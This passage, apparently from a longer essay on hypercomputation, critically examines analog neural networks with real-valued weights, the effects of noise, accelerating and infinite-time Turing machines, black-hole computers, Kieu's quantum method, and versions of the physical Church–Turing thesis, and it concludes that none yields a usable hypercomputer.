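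Siegelmann replies that a physical constant can affect a system even if nobody can measure it exactly. For example, the planets move according to the exact values of π, the gravitational constant and their own masses, whatever astronomers know. This is a reasonable defence of real numbers in a model of nature, but it doesn't answer Davis. π is computable. If some planet's mass were not, its exact path might also be uncomputable, but the path would not solve any problem people care about.

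Siegelmann also points out that a network doesn't need infinite precision at any moment. It could learn more digits of its weights while it runs, as long as each one arrives in time for the step that uses it. That removes the need to set a perfect weight at the start, but any digits a program learns from computable data are themselves computable. If the digits come from an uncomputable process in the environment, the network depends on that process as an external oracle.

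### What noise leaves

Davis's objection leaves open whether a network could use an uncomputable weight if it had one. Every physical device is subject to noise, small random disturbances of the values inside it. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen prove that any reasonable noise, however slight, reduces the networks to finite automata, even with real weights and unlimited time. Their proof assumes that the network must answer every question correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

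The reason resembles Turing's argument that a clerk can use only finitely many symbols. The network's values stay within fixed bounds, and noise blurs values that are very close together, so the network has only finitely many reliably distinguishable states. Noise also removes the extra power of networks with rational weights, because they match Turing machines only by storing an entire tape in the digits of a few numbers.

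Maass and Orponen also show that for every problem a finite automaton can solve, some network solves it with perfect reliability, as long as the noise never exceeds a certain size.

Gaussian noise limits a network more, because it has no maximum size and can occasionally change a value by a large amount. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag show that a network with such noise cannot even determine whether a string began with a 0 if the string can be any length. At each step, the noise has at least a fixed probability c of erasing all trace of the past, so the probability that any trace remains after r steps is at most (1 − c)ʳ. If c is 0.01, this bound is below 1% after 500 steps.

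Apart from a finite number of special cases, such a network can use only the last few symbols it received. It can tell whether a string ended with a 0, for example. A designer can make c smaller and the memory longer, but for any given network, some strings are longer than its memory.

These theorems concern networks with a fixed number of parts. They do not show that analogue hardware is always worse than digital hardware, since a digital computer with fixed memory is also a finite automaton. But a digital computer can gain memory by adding parts that each only have to distinguish 0 from 1. A network of fixed size can gain memory only by storing more digits in the same numbers, and noise soon makes the extra digits unreadable.

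Siegelmann accepts the theorems and helped to generalise them. In *On probabilistic analog automata* (2003), Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann find that under very mild conditions a noisy analogue machine can do no more than a finite automaton. Siegelmann replies that another kind of randomness preserves some of the extra power. Suppose a network has rational weights and a coin that lands heads with an uncomputable probability p. No neuron ever holds p, but the network can estimate it by counting heads.

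Finding k binary digits of p this way takes roughly 4ᵏ tosses, so ten digits take about a million. The network can therefore find only a few digits in polynomial time, and its power lies between P and P/poly.

The coin avoids the noise theorems only because the rest of the network still works exactly. The neurons need unlimited precision to imitate a Turing machine, and noise in their values would again reduce the network to a finite automaton. The probability p must also stay constant, and its digits must contain useful answers, so Davis's objection applies to the coin too.

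### An optical network

Younger, Redd and colleagues, including Siegelmann, report in *A Physical Machine Based on a Super-Turing Computational Model* that they built a network of this general kind and that it can do something digital machines cannot. Their device has up to 60 lasers, one for each neuron that sends a signal. An array of tiny mirrors dims the beams according to the weights, and photodetectors add up the light. The device then digitizes the results, and an ordinary computer applies the function that keeps each neuron's value within bounds and sends the values back to the lasers.

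For the test, the researchers trained the optical network to imitate the chaotic logistic map, 3.99x(1 − x). They also trained two simulated networks of the same design, one rounding its output to 9 binary digits and the other to 18. Each network then ran for 20,000 steps from a starting value of 0.2, using each output as the next input.

| Network | Precision | Repeats after | Lyapunov exponent |
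|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 9 binary digits | 22 steps | Not positive |
| Simulated | 18 binary digits | 109 steps | Not positive |
| Optical | 7 to 8 binary digits | No repetition found | 1.083 |

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast nearby values move apart. On average, the distance between them grows by a factor of e^λ per step, so a positive exponent is a sign of chaos. Younger and colleagues argue that a digital computer cannot produce true chaos because it always ends up repeating itself, but that their device can.

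The experiment shows a difference between a noisy machine and a noiseless one. But Younger and colleagues define a digital computer as a deterministic machine with limited memory and no source of true randomness, and any such machine eventually repeats itself. A computer that set the last digit of each output by a physical coin toss would not get stuck in a cycle, but nobody would conclude that it had gone beyond Turing machines in any useful sense. Younger and colleagues also cite the idea that a little true noise can prevent such cycles.

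Their training data are an even simpler counterexample. An ordinary computer generated the sequence with standard double-precision arithmetic. The sequence would take more than a million steps to repeat, far longer than the test, and its Lyapunov exponent was 0.624. A digital computer had therefore already produced both signs of chaos credited to the optical network.

The optical network also didn't follow the rule very closely. An exponent of 1.083 means nearby values moved apart by a factor of about 3 per step, compared with about 1.9 in the training data. Noise in the device may explain part of this difference, because noise also pushes nearby values apart.

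Younger and colleagues acknowledge that no test can prove that a system is chaotic. Even a proof of chaos would not show that the system can compute more than a Turing machine, because a computable rule with a computable starting value can be chaotic. No finite output could show this either, since every finite output is the beginning of some computable sequence, as Davis (2006) notes in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*.

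Their theoretical case relies on the coin model. They suggest that the randomness of the laser light acts like a coin whose probability of heads is a real number, such as 1/√2. But 1/√2 is computable, and a program with a fair coin can imitate a coin with that probability. The device would need an uncomputable probability, and nothing in the experiment suggests it had one.

### Networks on digital hardware

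The neural networks in today's AI systems mostly run on digital chips, which store each weight in a fixed number of bits. Textbook equations use real numbers because the usual training methods rely on calculus, but the chips round them. A 16-bit weight can store at most 16 yes-or-no answers, however long the network runs. A billion such weights can store at most 16 billion, which is still finite. A Turing machine can carry out every step of such a network exactly.

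The precision of the weights still affects how well networks perform. Cabessa and Strozecki tested recurrent networks that predict the next values in a series of measurements, and found that rounding the weights to fewer bits strongly affected the predictions. But all the networks in such a test have rational weights, so they differ in accuracy and the test doesn't show that precision changes what is computable.

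Siegelmann and Sontag wrote that their theory might be irrelevant to human cognition, since researchers often regard neurons as low-precision devices. The same caution applies to analogue chips for AI. Younger and colleagues expect analogue devices to have significant advantages in energy, speed, size and cost, but none of these requires an uncomputable weight, and their own device achieved only seven or eight bits of precision.

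## Infinitely many steps, and whether physics allows them

A neural network with real-valued weights can compute more than a Turing machine only if the digits of its weights contain an infinite amount of useful information. Other designs use ordinary symbols and rules, and get their extra power by finishing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Such a machine could find out whether a program ever stops by running it for infinitely many steps and then looking at the result. Whether this makes sense depends on how we define the machine's state after infinitely many steps, and the laws of physics determine whether anyone could build it.

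### A machine that keeps getting faster

The philosopher Bertrand Russell saw no contradiction in someone performing each operation in half the time of the one before. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, describe a universal Turing machine that works this way. If its first step takes one second, its first n steps take

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ seconds.

Within two seconds it has therefore taken every step, even of a program that never stops. It settles a halting question as follows:

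1. Write 0, for "never stops", on the first square of the tape.
2. Simulate the program, taking half as long over each step as over the last.
3. If the program stops, go back to the first square and change the 0 to a 1.

After two seconds, the accelerating machine's first square shows the right answer, and that answer is final. Kugel's trial-and-error procedure gives the same provisional answers, but without the acceleration, nobody can tell when the last one has arrived.

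A Turing machine's rules determine each state from the one before. Infinitely many steps lie between any given step and the two-second mark, so no state comes immediately before that mark, and the rules don't determine what is on the tape then. It seems reasonable to say that a square that has stopped changing keeps its value, and this is enough for the halting program.

Potgieter (2011), in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, gives an example where completing infinitely many steps isn't enough to produce an answer. A machine looks for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. It works through the whole numbers a hundred at a time. For each hundred, it writes 0 on the first square of its tape and changes this to 1 if it finds a pair. The square settles on 0 if the pairs eventually run out, but if they never do, it changes infinitely often and has no last value. The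 philosopher James Thomson had raised the same problem in 1954 with a lamp that someone switches on and off faster and faster.

Nayebi reports Oron Shagrir's view that the accelerating machine doesn't solve the halting problem, because it has the same structure as an ordinary Turing machine and therefore the same computing power, however quickly its steps occur. Reading an answer at the two-second mark requires an extra final stage, and a machine with that stage is no longer a Turing machine. This seems right, but it is a point about classification, since a device with the extra stage would still answer halting questions.

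Potgieter also proves that no accelerating machine can solve the halting problem for accelerating machines, using an argument like the one about H and D. Toby Ord and Tien Kieu reply that this limit doesn't make such machines less valuable, since people mostly want to know about ordinary programs.

If the squares are a centimetre wide and the machine's head moves one square in the first second, it would have to move faster than light on the 36th step. The mathematician Brian Davies avoided this problem in 2001 by replacing the machine with an endless chain of machines. Each machine performs one step of the simulation and builds a smaller, faster successor to do the next. If the program stops, a message travels back up the chain to the first machine. No machine has to do infinitely many things, and signals never exceed a fixed speed.

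However, the machines have to shrink without limit. If the first were a metre wide and each successor half as wide, the 31st would be about a nanometre across, or only a few atoms. Davies wanted a design consistent with the physics of 1850, and he accepts that quantum mechanics makes it impossible.

### Infinite-time Turing machines

The mathematicians Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis define the missing final state in *Infinite Time Turing Machines*. They number the stages of a computation 0, 1, 2 and so on, then add a stage called ω that comes after all of these. At ω, the head returns to the first cell, the machine enters a special "limit" state, and each cell gets a value that depends on its earlier values.

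| Values in the cell before the limit | Value at the limit |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 1 |

A cell that has settled keeps its value, and one that never settles becomes 1. The machine then continues with stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, until it reaches another limit and applies the same rule.

With this rule, the first cell in the twin-prime program shows 1 at stage ω if there are infinitely many pairs and 0 if there aren't. The machine can also determine whether a program stops on every input. A trial-and-error machine may fail at this because its answer keeps changing for ever, but the limit rule turns that endless change into a 1, meaning "yes".

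Infinite-time machines can decide every problem in the arithmetical hierarchy, and many beyond it, by passing through more limits. Mathematicians are still extending the model, for example in *Toward higher-order infinite time Turing machines* (2025).

The definition is consistent, but Hamkins and Lewis could have chosen a different limit rule. Setting unsettled cells to 0 would also be consistent, and no physical lamp or switch is known to follow either rule. Potgieter calls these devices machines in name only because nobody has suggested how to build one.

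### A computer outside a black hole

In general relativity, two clocks that take different paths can measure different amounts of time between meetings. A computer might therefore run forever at its normal speed while only a finite time passes for someone else. Itamar Pitowsky proposed a machine based on this idea in 1990, and David Malament and Mark Hogarth then found suitable spacetimes. In a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, the past of some event contains an entire path along which infinite time passes.

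Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, propose using a slowly rotating black hole. Such a hole has an outer horizon, from which nothing can return, and an inner horizon closer to the centre. The method has four steps:

1. The computer stays outside the hole, either in orbit or on Earth, and runs the program for as long as it lasts.
2. If the program stops, the computer sends a signal. Otherwise it sends nothing.
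3. The observer falls through the outer horizon towards the inner one.
4. When the observer reaches the inner horizon, the computer's entire endless history is in the past. If no signal has arrived, the program never stops.

*A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) confirms that the crucial event lies on the inner horizon, so the observer has to enter the black hole.

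This arrangement avoids Thomson's problem because nothing in it speeds up by its own clock, and neither the computer nor the observer completes infinitely many actions in a finite time. Etesi and Németi mention that it could settle whether set theory is consistent. The computer would search for a contradiction in the axioms, and if it sent no signal, the observer could conclude that there isn't one.

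In *SAD Computers and Two Versions of the Church–Turing Thesis*, Button (2009) summarises what such computers could decide. A computer that may send one signal can settle any Σ₁ or Π₁ question in the hierarchy. If it may send any finite number of signals, changing its answer each time, it can settle exactly the limit computable problems. An observer who could watch an endless series of these set-ups finish could settle more problems, and repeating this arrangement would reach every level of the hierarchy.

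### Physical objections and the authors' answers

Etesi and Németi conclude that the observer can get the answer without being destroyed. Anyone who falls into a non-rotating black hole ends up at its centre, but *The Riddle of Gravitation* (2011) explains that rotation produces a repelling effect, somewhat like a centrifugal force, that works against gravity. The design uses a huge black hole so that its centre is far from the horizon.

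Another objection is that time may come in tiny indivisible steps. According to *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009), Németi and Gyula Dávid found that this does not affect the set-up. That is plausible, since the computer needs endless time but never has to complete a step faster than normal.

The inner horizon is a more serious problem. As an observer approaches it, light from the entire infinite future outside arrives within a finite time, and this compression raises the energy of even faint light without limit. Many physicists therefore doubt that a real black hole has an inner horizon that anyone could reach safely. The strong cosmic censorship conjecture implies that no physically reasonable spacetime has the Malament–Hogarth property. Etesi himself, in *Note on a reformulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture*, calls the stability of these spacetimes an important open problem.

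*Hypercomputation* (2012) points out that black holes are also expected to evaporate very slowly because of quantum effects, which the usual description neglects. The hole might then disappear before the computer had completed its infinitely many steps.

Etesi and Németi answer objections like these by limiting their claim. They argue only that an idealised computer could do this under the laws of classical general relativity, without considering the actual state of the universe. They also accept that a better theory might overturn the result. Their example is the classical prediction that electrons orbiting a nucleus must emit radiation, which quantum mechanics overturned. This is a fair defence, but it makes the proposal weak evidence about real machines, because the inside of a black hole is one of the places where physicists most expect classical relativity to need correction.

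The computer would also need unlimited energy and memory. Hogarth and Davies answered that a Turing machine needs an unlimited tape, so anyone who rejects their machines for this reason should reject Turing's as well. Button argues that the two cases differ in an important way. Every calculation that stops uses a finite amount of tape, so a large enough universe could contain it, even if every possible universe is finite. But a black-hole computer needs unlimited resources in a single universe to establish that a program never stops.

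Button raises a similar problem about breakdowns. Suppose a computer has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of failing at each step. The chance that it is still working after 10¹⁵ steps is about 37%, and after 10¹⁶ steps it is about 0.005%. Over an endless run, the chance is zero unless failures become rarer quickly enough, and Button expects them to become more likely as the machine's memory grows. This makes the observer's inference unreliable, because a broken computer is silent too.

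Even if everything worked, the observer could not tell anyone at home the answer. Németi thinks the observer could come out of the hole and use the answer in further calculations, but by then the endless history of those who stayed with the computer would be over. The set-up also gives no reason to believe that people hypercompute, since nothing like it happens in a brain.

### Kieu's quantum method

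Ordinary quantum computers compute the same functions as Turing machines, some of them faster. Kieu proposed a different quantum process for Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no Turing machine can do this for every equation.

Kieu's method tests whether an equation such as x² − 2y² = 1 has a solution in whole numbers. It uses a quantum system that has an energy of (x² − 2y² − 1)² for each pair of whole numbers x and y. The lowest energy is zero if the equation has a solution, as this one does with x = 3 and y = 2, and above zero if it has none. The experimenter puts a simpler system into its lowest energy state and slowly changes the conditions until they match the equation. If the change is slow enough, the system probably ends up in its new lowest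 state, which the experimenter then measures.

It is hard to know how slowly the process must run. If a program could calculate a safe speed for every equation, a Turing machine could presumably solve the problem by simulating the device. Kieu thinks the device itself can reveal whether the speed is safe. Potgieter notes that critics, including Boris Tsirelson, have attacked the method, and that "quantum adiabatic" usually refers to processes no more powerful than standard quantum computing. Any extra power would have to come from the infinitely many energy levels, so the method, like the accelerating machine, seems to need an infinite resource that nobody knows how to control.

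### Three physical theses

Objections to particular designs don't show that every design will fail. The claim that every design will fail is a physical Church–Turing thesis. Copeland and Shagrir distinguished "modest", "bold" and "super-bold" versions of the thesis in a 2019 article. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini had introduced the first two terms, and Copeland and Shagrir added the third.

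| Version | Claim | Possible counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing computable | A device that computes the halting function |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system as accurately as required | A process that no program can follow |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of every system's behaviour | An uncomputable fact about a system's long-term behaviour |

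A physical process could refute the bold version without refuting the modest one, which covers only computing systems. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can lead from a computable starting state to an uncomputable later one. It is an open question whether such a starting state is physically possible. Even if it is, a wave that nobody uses to calculate anything is not a computing system.

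The bold version matters most for AGI. If it holds, as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle also implies, some program could in principle simulate a brain. If only the super-bold version fails, a program could still reproduce everything a brain does, but nobody could answer every general question about what the brain would do in an endless future.

### Undecidable questions in physics

Physicists have found a counterexample to the super-bold version, at least in theory. Every quantum material has a lowest possible energy. The material is "gapped" if a definite distance separates that energy from the next level, and "gapless" if the possible energies continue upwards without a break. Whether a material is gapped or gapless affects many of its properties.

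In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can tell, from a description of how neighbouring particles interact, whether a material is gapped. They designed a family of two-dimensional lattices whose gap depends on whether a certain program stops. The result strictly concerns infinite lattices, but a growing finite sample may look gapless until it reaches some enormous size and then become gapped. No program can calculate that size in general.

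Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that the materials in their proof are highly artificial. More importantly, Copeland and Shagrir point out that a Turing machine may still simulate each of these systems. Likewise, each movement of a universal Turing machine's head is computable, even though whether the machine ever stops is not.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, draw a much stronger conclusion from results like these. They argue roughly as follows:

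1. A computable theory of quantum gravity would be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in its language would have no proof in the system.
3. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the detailed states of particular black holes.
4. A complete theory must therefore include truths that no algorithm can generate.
5. A computer simulation runs an algorithm, so the universe cannot be a simulation.

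To complete the theory, Faizal and colleagues add a "truth predicate", which marks statements as true without deriving them. They cite Penrose's argument to support the idea that people have access to such truths.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that Faizal and colleagues confuse proving things about a process with running it. In Conway's Game of Life, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a pattern will eventually settle down. But a computer can still run the game, because each position follows from the previous one by a few simple rules. To show that nobody could simulate the universe, they would need to find a physical process whose next step depends on the answer to an undecidable problem.

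This reply seems decisive against step 5. Step 3 is also doubtful. Gödel's theorem supplies an unprovable sentence about numbers, and Faizal and colleagues assert, without deriving it, that such sentences correspond to black-hole states. Their truth predicate doesn't help physicists. By definition, no program can list its axioms, so nobody could work out all its predictions. But Redden goes too far in citing the Church–Turing thesis as the reason nobody has shown a hypercomputer to be physically possible. The original thesis is about human calculation and doesn't restrict physics.

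### Gandy's theorem

Robin Gandy tried to support a thesis about machines with the kind of analysis that Turing had applied to a clerk. In 1980 he set out four principles for any machine that works in separate steps without chance:

1. A fixed rule determines each state of the machine from the one before.
2. The machine consists of parts, which may consist of smaller parts, but only up to a fixed number of levels.
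3. The basic parts come in a limited number of types and fit together in a unique way.
4. What happens to each part in one step depends only on a limited neighbourhood.

Gandy based the fourth principle on two physical assumptions: parts have a minimum size, and no signal travels faster than light. Together these mean that only a limited number of parts can affect any one part in a single step. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine that satisfies the principles can compute. The theorem covers machines that change any number of parts at once, including the Game of Life.

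The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Gandy showed that weakening almost any of the principles makes every function computable. He also regretted that the fourth principle does not apply in Newtonian physics, where signals can travel arbitrarily fast.

Copeland and Shagrir argue that Gandy's principles are too narrow even for relativistic physics. The black-hole machine consists of two ordinary computers and respects the limits on size and speed. But if the program never stops, no immediately preceding state determines the observer's final state, which breaks the first principle. They still consider the machine deterministic, because its initial state fixes the final one. Nayebi replies that a machine nobody could build doesn't show that Gandy's account of real machines is too narrow. Both points seem fair. Gandy's theorem covers devices that finish after finitely many steps, and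 whether physics allows others is an empirical question.

Copeland and Shagrir also describe a universe in which time contains uncomputable information. Two machines share a tape, one printing only 1s and the other only 0s. If the intervals between their steps follow a suitable uncomputable pattern, the digits on the tape encode the answers to all halting questions. As with the weights of a neural network, the machines can produce these answers only because the timing already contains them.

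### Whether a person could use the device

In *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Piccinini defends the modest version by asking what it takes for a physical process to count as computing. The main condition is that a finite observer, such as a person, can use the process to obtain the values of a function. Piccinini divides this condition into six requirements, which Nayebi summarises. The table applies them to the black-hole computer, using Piccinini's verdicts, and to a device that tosses coins.

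| Requirement | Black-hole computer | Coin-tossing device |
|---|---|---|
| People can read the inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| One can define the problem without mentioning the device | Yes | No |
| Users can repeat the process | Yes | No |
| Users can choose which value to compute | Yes | No |
| Someone could build it | Unlikely | Yes |
| It finishes with a correct result at least sometimes | Unlikely | There is no correct result |

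In *Deflating Hypercomputation*, a blog post about the paper, Piccinini concludes that no recently proposed hypercomputer is usable in this sense, but allows that someone may invent one that is.

Schmitz argues in *On Epistemically Useful Physical Computation* that the requirement that someone could build the device is circular. To know which devices people can build, we must know which physical operations they can carry out reliably. But a computer could use those same operations, so we would need to know them before we could say what is physically computable. Schmitz thinks Piccinini avoids the circularity by assuming, without saying so, that builders follow procedures a Turing machine could follow.

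In quantum computing, for example, the laws of quantum mechanics allow a device to rotate a quantum state through an angle whose digits are uncomputable. The physicist Robert Geroch excludes such devices from the theory because building one to exact specifications step by step would already require hypercomputation. Schmitz considers this exclusion a good default, but warns that some theory might offer other ways of building things.

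This weakens the modest thesis as a general claim about physics, since the word "build" may already presuppose part of the conclusion. But it doesn't make any particular hypercomputer easier to build. The case against the black-hole computer rests on horizons, energy and breakdowns, not on how the builders work.

### What could confirm a hypercomputer

Suppose someone claims that a sealed box can answer every halting question. We can check its "stops" answers by running the programs until they stop. Running a program can never confirm that it doesn't stop, although people can sometimes prove it. An ordinary computer with a table of the answers could also pass any finite set of tests that the box passes. Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, concludes that it would be very difficult to verify that an alleged hypercomputer is one.

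In an unpublished manuscript from 1993, Gandy argued that the problem also affects designers. Any real device accepts only questions up to some length. Anyone who knows an upper limit on how long programs of that length can run before stopping can answer those questions with an ordinary computer, as with the busy beaver values. Gandy claimed that nobody could design an analogue machine that gives all the right answers without already knowing such a limit. He offered this as a challenge rather than a theorem. Kieu responded that the quantum method would produce the limit as one of its outputs and would be right only with high probability.

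Ord objected that even if we couldn't recognise a hypercomputer, one might still exist. Davis agreed, but replied that this counts against its usefulness.

Ordinary computers raise the same difficulty, since no finite set of tests can prove that a device would add numbers of every length correctly. We trust such a device because we understand how it works. A well-supported physical theory could likewise give us reason to trust a hypercomputer, if the theory implied that the device answers every question correctly. Davis himself mentions the physics of black holes as the kind of astounding development that might change the prospects for hypercomputers, and he puts the burden of proof on those who expect such a development.

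Ord's *Hypercomputation* compares hypercomputation to non-Euclidean geometry. Many mathematicians in the early nineteenth century dismissed that geometry as a fantasy, but Einstein's theory of 1915 used it to describe the real universe. The comparison is a good reason to keep studying hypercomputation. But physicists accepted Einstein's theory because measurements confirmed its surprising predictions, and no theory that allows a usable hypercomputer has comparable support.

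Even a successful theory with uncomputable predictions would leave some doubt. Measurements are finite in number and precision, so some computable theory would always fit the same data. Physicists would need other reasons to prefer the uncomputable theory, such as that it is simpler or explains more.

### Why random numbers don't help

An endless series of coin tosses is almost certain to be uncomputable, and quantum measurements seem to be random in the same way, so this kind of uncomputable output may already be common. Copeland and Shagrir therefore accept that the super-bold thesis is false if some physical system can produce random digits forever.

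Schmitz thinks quantum randomness also casts doubt on the modest thesis. But that thesis is about computing functions, and the coin-tossing device fails three of Piccinini's requirements. The only way to specify "the function whose nth value is the nth toss" is to refer to the tosses, a second run would give a different sequence, and the user cannot choose a question and get its answer.

A program can use random digits to solve ordinary problems, often quickly. Nayebi cites a theorem by Karel de Leeuw and colleagues that random digits don't let a program compute any new functions if the probabilities involved are computable. A deterministic program can get the same answers by adding up the probabilities, as it can for the random choices in NARS. An uncomputable probability could let a program compute more, but only if its digits already contained useful answers.

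Random events in the brain would therefore not prevent a computer from matching human intelligence. A program could imitate them with pseudorandom numbers, or the computer could use a physical source of randomness.
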